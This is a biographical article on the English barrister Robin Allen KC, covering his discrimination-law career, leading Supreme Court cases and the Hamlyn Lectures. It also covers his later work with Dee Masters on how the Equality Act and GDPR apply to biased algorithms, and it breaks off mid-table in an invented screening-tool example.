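# Robin Allen KC: a career in discrimination law and the move to the law of artificial intelligence

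## Career at the Bar and public roles

Robin Allen KC is an English barrister who has practised since 1974. He became known for his work in discrimination and employment law, where he has argued many of the test cases on the meaning of British equality statutes, and is now also known for his work in the law of artificial intelligence (AI). The two fields overlap because employers and public bodies use software to help decide whom to interview, promote or investigate, and those decisions can break equality law. He set up the AI Law Consultancy with fellow barrister Dee Masters in 2018, according to *Robin Allen QC*, a short profile in the Bar's magazine, *Counsel*.

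### The Bar and the terms of discrimination law

England and Wales have two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors usually deal with clients from day to day, while barristers, known together as the Bar, specialise in arguing cases in court and writing legal opinions. A person becomes a barrister when one of four societies in London, the Inns of Court, "calls" them to the Bar. Most barristers are self-employed and work in chambers, groups that share premises and staff. Members practise separately, so two barristers from the same chambers can appear against each other.

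The Crown appoints some senior barristers as King's Counsel (KC), a title that was Queen's Counsel (QC) until September 2022. Barristers call this "taking silk", and the holders "silks", after the silk gown they wear. Benchers are the senior members who govern an Inn of Court. A recorder is a part-time judge, typically a practising lawyer who sits for a few weeks a year.

The main discrimination statute in Great Britain is the Equality Act 2010, which replaced older Acts on sex, race, disability and other grounds. Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

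| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristic | A ground on which the Act forbids discrimination, such as age, disability, race or sex | Religion is a protected characteristic; loyalty to a football club is not |
| Direct discrimination | Treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic | A garage refuses to train a woman as a mechanic because she is a woman |
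| Comparator | The real or hypothetical person with whom a court compares the claimant | The woman points to a man with the same school results whom the garage took on |
| Indirect discrimination | Applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer or provider cannot justify it | A shop makes all staff work Saturdays, which shuts out Jews who keep the Sabbath |
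| Justification | The defence that a measure is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | The shop proves that it needs every member of staff on its busiest day |
| Reasonable adjustment | A change that an employer or service provider must make to remove a disabled person's disadvantage | A firm gives a blind clerk software that reads the screen aloud |
| Shifting burden of proof | The rule that once facts suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none | A panel asked only the women about childcare, so the employer must prove that sex played no part in its choice |

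Direct discrimination cannot be legally justified unless it is based on age, so the outcome of a case can depend on whether a court classes a practice as direct or indirect.

### From Oxford to head of chambers

Allen studied philosophy, politics and economics at University College, Oxford, from 1969 to 1972, according to *Robin Allen KC*, his entry in Middle Temple's directory of benchers. He joined Middle Temple as a student in April 1972. That year a group of Bar students began what became the Free Representation Unit, a charity whose volunteers represent people who cannot pay for a lawyer. The students met every week in a room above a pub in Clerkenwell Road to share out cases, according to Nicki Barclay, a volunteer with the unit, in the Law Gazette's *Celebrating a bono fide cause*. They appeared in industrial tribunals (now employment tribunals), which hear workers' claims against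 employers, and in appeals over supplementary benefit, a welfare payment of the time. Legal aid did not pay for representation in these cases.

David Abbott, as the unit's chief executive, called it the first organised pro bono initiative (free legal work for the public good) from within the legal profession. By its thirtieth anniversary, its volunteers were handling more than 1,000 cases a year. Middle Temple lists Allen as a co-organiser and as the first treasurer, in 1973. Barclay's history does not name the founders, so the source for Allen's role here is the Inn's entry.

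Middle Temple called Allen to the Bar on 26 November 1974. He advised the Legal Action Group, a charity that campaigns for access to justice, from 1978 to 1980, and chaired the London Youth Advisory Centre from 1984. He also edited and contributed to *How to Prepare a Case for an Industrial Tribunal* (1987), a practical manual on the kind of hearing in which the Free Representation Unit had started.

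The lawyers who influenced Allen were reformers. In a 2016 newspaper column, which his chambers, Cloisters, reprinted as *Robin Allen QC is The Times Lawyer of the Week*, he named Tony Gifford first, for setting every legal problem, however small, in a wider political and economic context. Gifford had founded Britain's first law centre, in North Kensington, in 1970, according to Doughty Street Chambers' profile *Lord Anthony Gifford KC*.

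Gifford set out to change a closed Bar. A memoir by one of his contemporaries, Doughty Street Chambers' *Our history*, describes sets that turned away women and minorities, and clerks who lived on commission and refused work from solicitors with civil liberties clients. Barristers practised only from within the four Inns. Gifford got permission to open chambers elsewhere and to pay clerks a salary, then started a set in Covent Garden whose members pooled their fees. Allen's second influence was Stephen Sedley, later a Court of Appeal judge, who he said had shown him how to take Gifford's approach further. He also credited the women lawyers, including his wife, who had kept their careers going "against terrible odds".

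He joined Cloisters, a London chambers, in 1988 and has stayed there. In the column he called it the best decision he had taken as a lawyer.

Published profiles give different years for Allen's appointment as Queen's Counsel. Cloisters' *Robin Allen KC*, his chambers' page, gives 1995, while Legal 500's *Robin Allen KC* gives 1994, although Cloisters supplied the text of both. The official notice in The London Gazette (1995) supports the later year, listing a Robert Geoffrey Bruere Allen among the Queen's Counsel appointed on 25 April 1995. The Independent's *Queen's Counsel* (1995), a list of that year's appointments, includes the same name but no Robin Allen, so this is very probably him under his formal first names.

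Sources differ more widely on when he was elected a bencher. Middle Temple gives 9 June 2004 and Legal 500 gives 1994. Middle Temple's date is more reliable because the Inn made the election. The Inn also records that he became an assistant recorder in 1997 and a full recorder in 2000. Cloisters says he sat as a recorder in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, from 1998 to 2021. Legal 500 gives "2000-2001", but the second year looks like a misprint for 2021.

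In the late 1990s he chaired the Employment Law Bar Association, the body for barristers in his field (1996 to 1998 according to Cloisters, 1997 to 1999 according to Middle Temple). In 1997 he and David Bean, later a Court of Appeal judge, founded a service of volunteer advisers for employment appeals. He headed Cloisters from 2002 to 2018, though Middle Temple describes him as joint head until 2005.

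In 2009 he joined the Bar of Northern Ireland, which has its own courts and equality law. In 2016 he appeared in its Court of Appeal for the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, in a dispute over a bakery's refusal to decorate a cake.

Cloisters, his chambers, says he has over 155 reported cases in the *Industrial Relations Law Reports* and that no other barrister has more. The series publishes employment judgments that its editors consider legally important, so the figure excludes routine hearings. Cloisters also counts over 40 cases in which he was instructed in the House of Lords or the Supreme Court, which replaced it in 2009. Legal 500 gives nearly the same totals, but Cloisters supplied its text. His clients have included low-paid workers, bank directors, trade unions and large companies, and he has appeared for both claimants and employers.

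### Public roles

Allen's first role in government concerned the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts and requires public authorities to respect it. The Act became law in November 1998 but did not come fully into force until 2 October 2000, and the Home Office set up a Human Rights Task Force to help prepare. In a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2000), the minister Mike O'Brien credited the task force with issuing guidance, helping public authorities get ready and making the public aware of the Act. Cloisters states that Allen represented the Bar Council, which speaks for barristers in England and Wales, on the task force and chaired a sub-committee on publicity for the launch.

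The parliamentary record does not quite match this. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, listed the members in Hansard (2000) that June, and neither Allen nor anyone from the Bar Council was among them. Another written answer, Hansard's *Task forces*, offers a likely explanation. It mentions a subsidiary group that received the task force's papers and could attend its meetings on matters of particular interest, and Allen may have belonged to that group. Middle Temple nonetheless lists him as a member of the task force from 1999 to 2001.

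From 2000 to 2002 he chaired the Bar Pro Bono Unit, now called Advocate, a charity that finds barristers to act for free for people who cannot afford to pay. It did roughly what the Free Representation Unit had done with students, but with barristers from across the Bar. The evidence for his chairmanship is the three professional profiles, which agree on the dates.

Allen began working for the European Commission in 1993, when, according to Middle Temple, he was an expert adviser on the law affecting the most disadvantaged people. Cloisters adds that he advised the Commission on the content of "the first two key equality Directives", which are European Union laws that member states must carry into their own legislation. These are presumably the two directives of 2000. One forbids discrimination on grounds of race or ethnic origin, in work and in areas such as education and housing. The other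 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in work and training. Both contain the shifting burden of proof, and the second led Britain to legislate against age discrimination at work in 2006. If the account is right, Allen helped shape rules that he later argued over in court. The account of his advice on the directives comes from Cloisters and from *We are delighted to welcome Robin Allen KC*, a notice by the Discrimination Law Association, which he helped to found. Neither source specifies what he advised.

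From 2002 to 2007 Allen was special adviser to the Disability Rights Commission, the public body that promoted and enforced disability rights in Great Britain until the Equality and Human Rights Commission took over its work. The first general disability statute dated only from 1995, and its duty to make reasonable adjustments had no equivalent in the older law on sex and race, so the courts had little precedent to follow. When *The Times* asked him in 2016 how he would like people to remember him, he named this work and the charity for victims of the London bombings of July 2005, where he was a trustee. By his account, the trustees raised and gave out £12 million within 13 months.

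Allen chaired the Bar Council's equality committee from 2013 to 2019. The Discrimination Law Association says the committee focused in those years on helping women and carers stay in practice and on training lawyers who might become judges. After one set of appointment figures, Allen told *Counsel*, "We cannot go on having no [ethnic minority] applications for senior judicial roles." When *The Times* asked him what law he would enact, he listed steps towards a more diverse judiciary, including training for people before they apply.

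The Bar Council had by then begun to argue for such a scheme in the Judicial Diversity Forum, where judges, ministry officials, the appointments commission and the legal professions meet. The forum endorsed the idea in the summer of 2017, and the government agreed to pay for it in April 2018. Responding in the Bar Council's *Barristers respond to government announcement on diversity of judges*, Allen explained that people from non-traditional backgrounds often do not apply because judicial work is a mystery to them, and that training could help them understand it.

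The Pre-Application Judicial Education programme opened on 24 April 2019. The UK Judiciary's *Pre-Application Judicial Education Programme (PAJE)* describes its two parts. Anyone can watch ten short videos in which judges talk about their work, on subjects such as decision-making, ethics and resilience. Those who have watched all ten can apply for a judge-led discussion course of four two-hour workshops. Women, ethnic minority lawyers, disabled lawyers and those from outside litigation have priority for places. Equality law allows this as positive action, which means giving extra help to an under-represented group without preferring a weaker candidate for the job itself. The workshops do not coach participants for the selection exercise.

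Allen's contribution is hard to separate from the work of the six bodies in the forum. In the Bar Council's *New support for barristers seeking judicial careers*, its chair, Richard Atkins, said only that the programme was based on a concept that the Council and Allen's committee had been keen to progress. Lord Kakkar, who chaired the Judicial Appointments Commission, gave some outside support for Allen's role by singling out his part in the forum in a speech that *Counsel* reported. At the launch, in *New programme to boost judicial diversity* (2019), Kakkar left it to the Commission to report the programme's effect on appointments in later years.

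Cloisters also lists Allen as counsel to the Windrush Lessons Learned Review in 2019, an internal government review with independent oversight by Wendy Williams. The Home Secretary commissioned it after officials had wrongly detained, removed or denied services to people, many of them from the Caribbean, who had lived lawfully in Britain for decades. In *Windrush Lessons Learned Review*, Williams (2020) found failings consistent with some elements of the definition of institutional racism and made 30 recommendations. She wrote that the Home Office should acknowledge the wrong, accept more outside scrutiny and change its culture. Cloisters does not disclose what Allen advised, so none of these findings can be traced to him.

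Since 2022 Allen has represented the Local Government Association in the COVID-19 inquiry. The association speaks for councils, and he had already advised it after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. It is a core participant, which allows it to see evidence in advance and address the inquiry. The Local Government Association (2023) said it sought this status because its members include over 99% of England's principal councils and because councils did much of the work of bringing the country through the pandemic.

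The MJ, a magazine for local government, reported Allen's central complaint, that ministers had failed "to make the best use of local government" and that "so much more could have been done". The work has continued through the inquiry's later stages. The Local Government Association's *Opening Statement for LGA* (2025) covered the care sector in June, and a further statement by the Local Government Association (2025) covered economic support in October. Neither opening passage names the advocate, but in both the speaker mentions having represented the association in earlier parts of the inquiry, which suggests that it was Allen.

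## Leading cases on equal treatment

### Part-time judges' pensions

Allen sat as a recorder, a part-time judge, for more than twenty years, and one of his longest cases concerned recorders' pay. Recorders received a fee for each day in court, worth 1/220 of the annual salary of a circuit judge, the full-time judge whose work most resembles theirs. Unlike circuit judges, they had no pension. Dermod O'Brien, a barrister who was a recorder from March 1978 until he retired in March 2005, asked the government for a pension in proportion to the time he had worked. The government refused because he held an office and was not, in its view, a worker. O'Brien brought a claim in an employment tribunal in September 2005, and Allen represented him in the Supreme Court with Rachel Crasnow, also of Cloisters.

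O'Brien relied on a European directive of 1997, which the United Kingdom had to implement by 7 April 2000. It forbids employers to treat part-time workers less favourably than comparable full-timers unless they can justify the difference on objective grounds. The British regulations expressly excluded judges who earned a daily fee, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal agreed that judges were not workers. The Supreme Court then referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. The EU court ruled in 2012 that a state could exclude judges only if their relationship with the Ministry of Justice differed substantially, by its nature, from ordinary employment. The Supreme Court decided that it did not, so the ministry had to justify the difference in pensions.

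In *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice*, Hope and Hale (2013) rejected each of the ministry's reasons for denying pensions to fee-paid part-time judges. The ministry argued that recorders could save for old age out of their practices, while full-time judges had almost no other income. But a barrister cannot earn fees from practice on a day spent sitting as a judge, and a pension is part of the pay for that day. Many other fee-paid judges had no practice, and some sat part-time because they had children or relatives to look after. The ministry also said that full-timers contributed more, since they tried the longer cases and did the paperwork. The court answered that an employer should pay extra for extra duties. The ministry also claimed that the pension attracted good lawyers to full-time posts, but the courts needed good part-timers too, and nobody had shown that denying them a pension helped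 to recruit anyone else.

The ministry's remaining argument was about cost. It accepted that cost alone could not justify discrimination but argued that cost combined with other reasons might. The judges held that a state may decide how much to spend on pensions but must then divide the sum without discriminating. The ministry's case was weaker because it had worked out most of its reasons after it excluded fee-paid judges in 2000. Its aim at the time, if it had one, was to save money. O'Brien won a pension on terms equivalent to a circuit judge's.

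The next dispute was over how many of his years of service counted towards his pension. The ministry agreed that his earlier service helped him to qualify, but said that only work done after 7 April 2000 should affect the pension's size. That would have cut the years counted from 27 to just under five. The table shows the effect on an imaginary recorder with the same dates who sat 22 days a year, compared with a full-time judge's 220. It assumes a final full-time salary of £100,000 and uses the formula in the 1993 pensions Act, under which 20 years' full-time service earns a pension of half the final salary.

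| Service counted | Full-time equivalent | Yearly pension |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2000 only (about 5 years) | 0.5 years | £1,250 |
| From 1978 (about 27 years) | 2.7 years | £6,750 |

A new rule does not normally reopen a legal situation that is already final, but it governs the future effects of one that is still running. The ministry said that a pension is deferred pay, earned day by day, so O'Brien's lack of a pension for his first 22 years was final before the directive applied. Allen argued that discrimination in a pension takes effect when the pension falls due. O'Brien won in the employment tribunal in August 2013, then lost in the Employment Appeal Tribunal in March 2014 and the Court of Appeal in October 2015, according to the law report *Ministry of Justice v O'Brien (No 2)* (Sutherland, 2017). In *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice*, Reed (2017) recorded that most of the Supreme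 Court justices were inclined to agree with O'Brien but found the answer unclear enough to refer the question to the EU court a second time.

The EU court ruled for O'Brien in November 2018. It accepted that a worker may acquire pension rights at the end of each period of service. But the worker can use those rights only later, when the periods are added together, so O'Brien's position was not yet final in 2000. Cloisters' *Judgment handed down in the case of O'Brien v Ministry of Justice* pointed out that the reasoning could help other people excluded from a benefit before a directive came into force.

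Many judges were still at risk of being too late, because a claim had to reach the tribunal within three months of the less favourable treatment. Lawyers often hold several judicial posts, one after another or at once, and the tribunal had ruled that time ran from the end of each post. In *Miller* Allen represented four judges whose claims were too late under that ruling. One had been a full-time district judge for nearly seven years while also sitting part-time on mental health cases. Allen argued that under the pensions Act a judge's pension is based on their whole service and is paid when they retire from judicial office, not when they leave any one post.

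In *Miller and others v Ministry of Justice*, Carnwath (2019), with the support of all four other justices, held that a part-time judge could complain during service that the post carried no pension, and again at retirement when no pension arrived. This answered the ministry's objection that if the wrong occurred only at retirement, younger judges would have nothing to complain about until then. In a statement quoted in Legal Futures' *MoJ's bill for part-time judges' pensions "could reach £1bn"*, Allen and Crasnow said it had seemed "deeply unfair" to make people sue before they retired.

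The ministry accepted the ruling within days. Ministry of Justice (2019) said it would count earlier posts for judges who were still serving or had retired since 2 December 2012, up to the scheme's normal limit of 20 years. New Law Journal's *Part-time judges win pension rights case* (2018) put the cost of the EU ruling at £750 million. After *Miller*, the claimants' solicitors, acting for around 400 judges, told the Law Gazette that the bill could reach £1 billion. Cloisters describes the whole litigation as a £2 billion claim.

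The government set up a pension scheme for fee-paid judges in 2017. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Judicial Pensions (Fee-Paid Judges) Amendment Regulations 2023* (2023) describes that year's amendments, which extended the scheme to service before April 2000 and added twenty more kinds of post. Officials are still working out what individuals are owed. According to the ministry's consultation paper *The Judicial Pensions (Amendment) Regulations 2027* (2026), they must check the records of nearly every member and do not expect to finish before 2027. The paper proposes giving some judges until the end of 2029 to decide whether to buy extra benefits.

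### Age: Homer and Seldon

On 25 April 2012 the Supreme Court decided two age discrimination cases, and Allen acted for the claimant in both. They were the court's first cases on indirect and direct age discrimination.

Terence Homer, a retired police officer, worked as a legal adviser on West Yorkshire Police's criminal law database. When he joined in 1995, experience could make up for the lack of a law degree. His employer later introduced a pay structure that reserved the top grade for people with a law degree. Homer was by then in his early sixties and had to retire at 65. A part-time degree would have taken him about four years, so he could not finish it in time to benefit.

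Homer's claim was for indirect discrimination because the rule was the same for everyone. The Court of Appeal had rejected it, reasoning that his approaching retirement held him back and that anyone about to leave, for any reason, would have had the same difficulty. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment in the Supreme Court, thought this was the wrong comparison. Homer was about to leave because of his age, and people in his age group could not get the benefit of the top grade while younger colleagues could.

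The employer could still try to justify the rule. Recruiting and keeping good staff was a legitimate aim, but the tribunal had not separated the question of whether requiring a degree was a suitable way to pursue it from whether it was necessary. A degree might be a sensible requirement for new recruits but unnecessary for advisers already doing the work. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the tribunal to weigh the harm to older staff against the importance of the aim, and to consider whether an exception for existing staff would have served as well. Homer appears to have won at the second hearing.

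Leslie Seldon was a partner in Clarkson Wright and Jakes, a firm of solicitors in Kent. The partnership agreement required partners to retire at the end of the year in which they turned 65, so he had to retire at the end of 2006. This was direct discrimination, but the firm could still try to justify it because it was based on age.

Allen argued for a strict version of that defence and largely succeeded on the principle. Lady Hale held that an employer or firm must point to a social policy aim in the public interest, and that cutting costs or becoming more competitive would not qualify. She drew two broad kinds of acceptable aim from the European cases: fairness between generations, which includes making room for younger workers, and dignity, such as sparing older people a humiliating argument about whether they can still do the job. The aim must also fit the business, so a firm with no trouble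 recruiting young people could hardly rely on a need to recruit them.

Seldon still lost. The firm said that a fixed retirement age gave younger solicitors a prospect of partnership, let it plan ahead and avoided the need to push out underperforming partners, and the court accepted these as legitimate aims. It sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the firm could justify the age of 65 in particular. In 2013 the tribunal found that it could, and in 2014 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision. Both took account of conditions in 2006, when the state pension age for men was 65 and the law let employers retire their staff at that age. A firm did not have to prove that 65 was the only age it could have chosen.

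The government had abolished the general retirement age of 65 in 2011, so employers who wanted to keep a fixed age now had to defend it under the test in *Seldon*. The test Allen had argued for therefore mattered more to later employees than to his client.

### Disability: the wheelchair space on the bus

In February 2012 Doug Paulley, who uses a wheelchair, tried to catch a bus from Wetherby to Leeds. A woman with a sleeping child in a pushchair was in the wheelchair space. A sign asked passengers to give up the space for wheelchair users, and the driver asked her to move. She said the pushchair would not fold, and the driver did nothing more. Paulley had to wait for the next bus and missed his train. He sued the operator, FirstGroup, for failing to make a reasonable adjustment, and the county court awarded him £5,500. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

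Allen represented Paulley in the Supreme Court, which gave judgment in January 2017. The case was difficult because the woman was not FirstGroup's employee and had broken no clear rule. Paulley's side argued that the company should have required her to move and, if necessary, made her leave the bus. The judges did not go that far, because a passenger might have a good reason to stay where she was and it was doubtful that a driver had the legal power to remove her.

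They did hold that a policy of asking once and then giving up was not enough. If a driver thinks a refusal is unreasonable, he should consider doing more to persuade the passenger, such as repeating the request as a firm instruction or, where the timetable allows, stopping the bus for a few minutes to pressure her.

By four votes to three, the court refused to restore the damages. Paulley had to show that the company's failure had caused him some loss, and the trial judge had not found that a firmer request would probably, or even possibly, have got the woman to move. The minority thought the original award should stand. The result gave wheelchair users priority over the space, but they still depended on how hard a driver was willing to press the other passenger to move and on whether that passenger agreed.

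### Rights in conflict: Lee v Ashers

In May 2014 Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" from Ashers, a Belfast bakery. He wanted it for an event marking the end of a week of campaigning against homophobia. The owners, Daniel and Amy McArthur and Daniel's parents, were Christians who believed marriage could only be between a man and a woman. They took the order, then cancelled it and refunded him. Lee sued with the support of the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, which instructed Allen for the appeals.

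Lee won in the county court, which awarded him £500, and again in Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal in October 2016. The appeal judges accepted that Lee's being gay was not the reason the bakers refused his order. They still found direct discrimination, because the slogan supported a right that only gay and bisexual people would use, and Lee was associated with that group. On this view, the bakery could refuse all political slogans but could not choose among them in this way.

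The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in October 2018. Lady Hale found that the bakers would also have refused a heterosexual customer who ordered the same cake as Lee. They objected to the message, and people of every sexual orientation supported gay marriage. The link between the slogan and gay people as a group was too loose for the refusal to count as discrimination by association.

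Lee also claimed discrimination on grounds of political opinion, a claim he could bring in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The court found this claim harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to separate a person's opinion from a message that states it. But the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of religion and expression, including the freedom not to express a belief one does not hold. The court therefore read the equality law so as not to force the bakers to produce a message with which they profoundly disagreed. They would still have broken the law if they had refused to sell Lee an ordinary cake because he was gay or because he supported gay marriage.

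Lee then applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Cloisters still lists Allen as acting in that application, but the court declared it inadmissible by a majority in a decision published in January 2022. Lee had relied on equality legislation in the domestic courts and had not invoked his own Convention rights, so those courts had no chance to weigh them against the bakers' rights. The court therefore did not decide whether the Supreme Court had struck the right balance, and the 2018 judgment stands.

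### The Hamlyn Lectures

In autumn 2018, Allen gave the Hamlyn Lectures, an annual public series that Lord Denning opened in 1949. He spoke on age in Belfast, on equal pay in Edinburgh and on conflicts of rights in London. *Making Comparisons in Equality Law* (Allen, 2020) revises the lectures and adds a general chapter on why the law compares people. Allen wrote there that he wished *Lee* had ended differently and was certain that lawyers would come back to it.

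Allen examines the principle, repeatedly stated by European and British courts, that comparable situations must be treated alike and different situations differently, unless there is an objective justification for doing otherwise. He finds this puzzling. If two people are in the same position, it is hard to see what could justify treating them differently, and if something does justify it, it is hard to see why anyone would call their positions the same. The principle requires judges to compare situations, but it does not identify which differences matter.

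He concludes that comparison and justification are "two sides of the same coin", although British legislation separates them. When a man complains about special treatment given to pregnant women, for example, the statute requires courts to disregard that treatment. Parliament could have reached the same result by calling the treatment justified. The separation matters because a claimant who fails at the comparison usually loses before the court examines the defendant's reasons, as happened with Lee's claim about sexual orientation.

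Allen prefers the approach of the Strasbourg court, which considers the facts and the reasons for the treatment together and seldom insists on an exact comparator. He does not propose that British judges simply adopt it, because the legislation requires a comparison and he thinks most people understand discrimination in those terms. He also concedes that this approach hardly makes results easier to predict. He advises judges to examine the whole context, to say openly which differences they have treated as important, and to remember that their sense of who is comparable reflects their own time.

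He illustrates this last point with a case he lost. In 1984 he acted for Ms Simpson, whose female partner had died. Harrogate council wanted to evict her from their home because the tenancy had been in her partner's name. A surviving partner of the opposite sex could have taken over the tenancy if the couple had lived together "as husband and wife". Allen went to the Court of Appeal with a list of famous women who had shared their lives, among them Gertrude Stein and Alice B. Toklas. Sir Tasker Watkins, the senior judge, cut him short. Watkins held that ordinary people would see no real resemblance between such a relationship and a marriage.

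The Court of Appeal took the same view in 1997, but in 2004 the House of Lords decided the other way in a similar case and Parliament created civil partnerships. Allen presents this as a change in what society was ready to compare. That explains only part of the change, because by 2004 the Human Rights Act also required judges to read older statutes compatibly with Convention rights where possible.

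Claire Powell of the law firm Leigh Day reviewed the book for the journal of the Discrimination Law Association, which Allen helped to found (2021). She thought the chapter on conflicting rights was the best because it put complex legal arguments into everyday language, and she recommended the book to readers who are not lawyers. Her review is warm and mostly descriptive, and she does not test Allen's central claim that comparison and justification are fundamentally the same inquiry.

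## How he came to artificial intelligence in 2018

### From a blog post to a consultancy

Allen's work on artificial intelligence began with *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence*, an article he wrote with Dee Masters, a colleague at Cloisters, for their chambers' website. It is about when a business would be liable under the Equality Act for using software that discriminates. Their next article dates it to November 2017, but Masters's list of publications gives July 2018, perhaps because Cloisters republished it then.

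Masters became a barrister in 2004. According to Cloisters' *Dee Masters*, she started with equal pay claims by low-paid women in the NHS in the north of England, and has since acted for employers too. Allen led her in *Seldon* and in several equal pay appeals. She has headed the employment group at Cloisters since 2016. In May 2014 she trained judges in Trier, Germany, on the shifting burden of proof. This rule became central to the argument she and Allen made about software.

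Allen and Masters explained the timing of their first article by saying that commentators had begun to describe technology that treated people worse because of their race, disability, gender or sexual orientation. They took most of their examples from one book, *Technically Wrong* by Sara Wachter-Boettcher, and named no client or case that had led them to the subject. In *Counsel* in January 2024, they wrote only, "We saw these problems coming".

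Allen gave a paper at a meeting in Trier on 11 and 12 June 2018. On 4 July he and Masters spoke to the Discrimination Law Association. Cloisters' *Algorithms, Apps and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) linked the talk to the popularity of their blog. Their second article, on data protection, appeared the next day, and Inner Temple Library (2018) gives the same date. In November the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2018) carried an article that merged the two articles, with some cuts and new material. Allen gave the Hamlyn Lectures that autumn.

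Allen and Masters also date the AI Law Consultancy to 2018, without giving a month. AI Summit London's *Dee Masters* describes the consultancy's field as the law on AI as it relates to discrimination, human rights, employment and data protection. Their *Government automated-decision making* shows that by late 2019 Allen and Masters were running the consultancy's website, the AI Law Hub.

### How software comes to discriminate

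An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task. The first article put much of the blame on the people who write those steps, because their unexamined assumptions end up in the code. It also warned about machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from past data and can absorb past discrimination from that data.

In *Counsel*, Allen and Masters identified three causes of bias, one of which is unrepresentative data. Facial recognition software that has learnt mostly from white men's faces makes more mistakes with other people. In their second article, Allen and Masters had quoted a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial programs that classify faces by sex. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a balanced set of faces and used it to measure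 the bias, but Allen and Masters treated it as a cure.

Software can also learn a discriminatory correlation. In 2015 Amazon built a tool to pick out promising job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired. Most of them were men, so the tool learnt to favour men. Amazon could examine its own model, and when it found the correlation it dropped the tool. The BBC reported this in October 2018, after Allen and Masters had warned about software that matches applicants' CVs to those of existing staff.

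The last cause is inflexibility. Software generalises from the cases it has seen, and its generalisations may not fit atypical people. Allen and Masters cited research on video interviews, where software could mark down applicants whose disability affected how they came across. A human interviewer could make allowances for this, but the screening tools of the time could not.

### The argument under the Equality Act

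Allen and Masters argued that the Equality Act's definitions cover algorithms, although the Act does not mention them. Their clearest example of direct discrimination came from PureGym, a British gym chain. In 2015 Louise Selby, a paediatrician, found that her swipe card would not let her into the women's changing room. The software used members' titles to determine which room they could enter, and it coded "Doctor" as male. PureGym had not intended this or known about it, and another company had written the software, but none of this affected PureGym's liability. Allen and Masters advised businesses to question their suppliers about equality and to make them agree to cover the cost of any claim.

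Case law supports them on intention. In a 2009 case about a Jewish school's admissions, Lord Mance explained that a decision is directly discriminatory if the decision-maker's own reason was racial, or if the ground for the decision was inherently racial, however good the motive. In training slides for lawyers, Kelly Lyth uses this distinction to ask when an algorithm discriminates directly.

Another of their examples is weaker. The online shop Etsy sent a lesbian customer a Valentine's Day message suggesting gifts "for him". If Etsy sent every woman the same message, it treated lesbian and heterosexual women alike. The more natural claim would be indirect discrimination, which a business can try to justify.

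As an example of indirect discrimination, Allen and Masters described Facebook's check for false names, which in 2014 rejected Shane Creepingbear, a member of the Kiowa tribe of Oklahoma. The check applied to everyone, but it recognised mostly western names. Hiring software that looks for people who resemble the current staff raises a similar problem. If most of the staff are white men, other applicants are likely to score lower. Allen and Masters thought a rejected applicant might have a claim for indirect discrimination and perhaps one for direct discrimination. They also foresaw harassment claims over offensive automatic labels, and claims for reasonable adjustments where a product was designed as if every user were healthy.

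The version in *Briefings* added a decided case, *Gibbs v Westcroft Health Centre*. The employer had scored a pregnant employee's absences with the Bradford Factor, a formula that squares the number of separate absences and multiplies the result by the total days missed. Five separate one-day absences score 125, while one five-day absence scores 5. The tribunal found that applying the formula mechanically to pregnancy-related illness was unlawful. But the Bradford Factor is arithmetic that anyone can check, so the case did not settle how the law treats a score that nobody can explain.

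### Proof and data protection

The burden of proof shifts only after the claimant has proved facts that suggest discrimination, and proving them may be very difficult when software is involved. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, had to analyse 7,000 risk scores to show that a tool wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Few claimants could afford such an investigation.

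Allen and Masters therefore turned to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect in May 2018. In *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, they asked whether the regulation could stop biased software or at least expose it. The table lists the rights they considered.

| GDPR right | Possible use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22: to avoid a decision made only by software | Challenging an online test that alone decides who gets an interview | No help if a manager makes the final decision, a contract makes the processing necessary or another law authorises it |
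| Article 21: to object to the use of personal data | Making an organisation stop profiling someone | Applies only to some legal grounds for using data, and strong reasons can override it |
| Article 13: to "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Finding out how a tool reaches its decisions | The regulator's guidance accepted a general explanation, and nobody had to disclose the algorithm |
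| Article 15: to see one's own data | Finding out whether a tool used sex or race, or something linked to them, such as part-time work | Does not reveal other people's data |

Allen and Masters concluded that Article 15 of the GDPR was the most useful to claimants and that the GDPR would rarely stop a biased tool by itself. In 2018 they followed the British regulator's view that a lender could rely on a credit agency's automatic score. The EU court has since interpreted Article 22 more broadly. Cloisters' *News and Insights* reported in December 2023 that the court had classed credit scoring as an automated decision. The ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts.

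They also suggested using a system's secrecy against the organisation that relied on it. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 Danish equal pay case, women earned less than men on average and could not tell how their employer set individual pay supplements. The EU court held that the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. Allen and Masters argued that the same principle applied to software, because an employer that cannot explain its tool's decision cannot show that the reason for it was not discriminatory.

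In *Danfoss*, the burden of proof shifted only because the women could point to a difference in average pay as well as to secrecy. Xenidis (2024) quotes the passage in which the court says so. A claimant faced with unexplained software therefore still needs some evidence that it produces different results for different groups.

### An invented example

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on 300 job applications (all figures here are invented). The tool passes 60 of the 200 men (30%) and 18 of the 100 women (18%). At the men's rate, 30 women would have passed. If sex made no difference to the results, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. A rejected woman claims indirect discrimination.

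| Question | Who must prove it | Evidence | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool put women at a disadvantage? | The applicant | The two pass rates | The employer |
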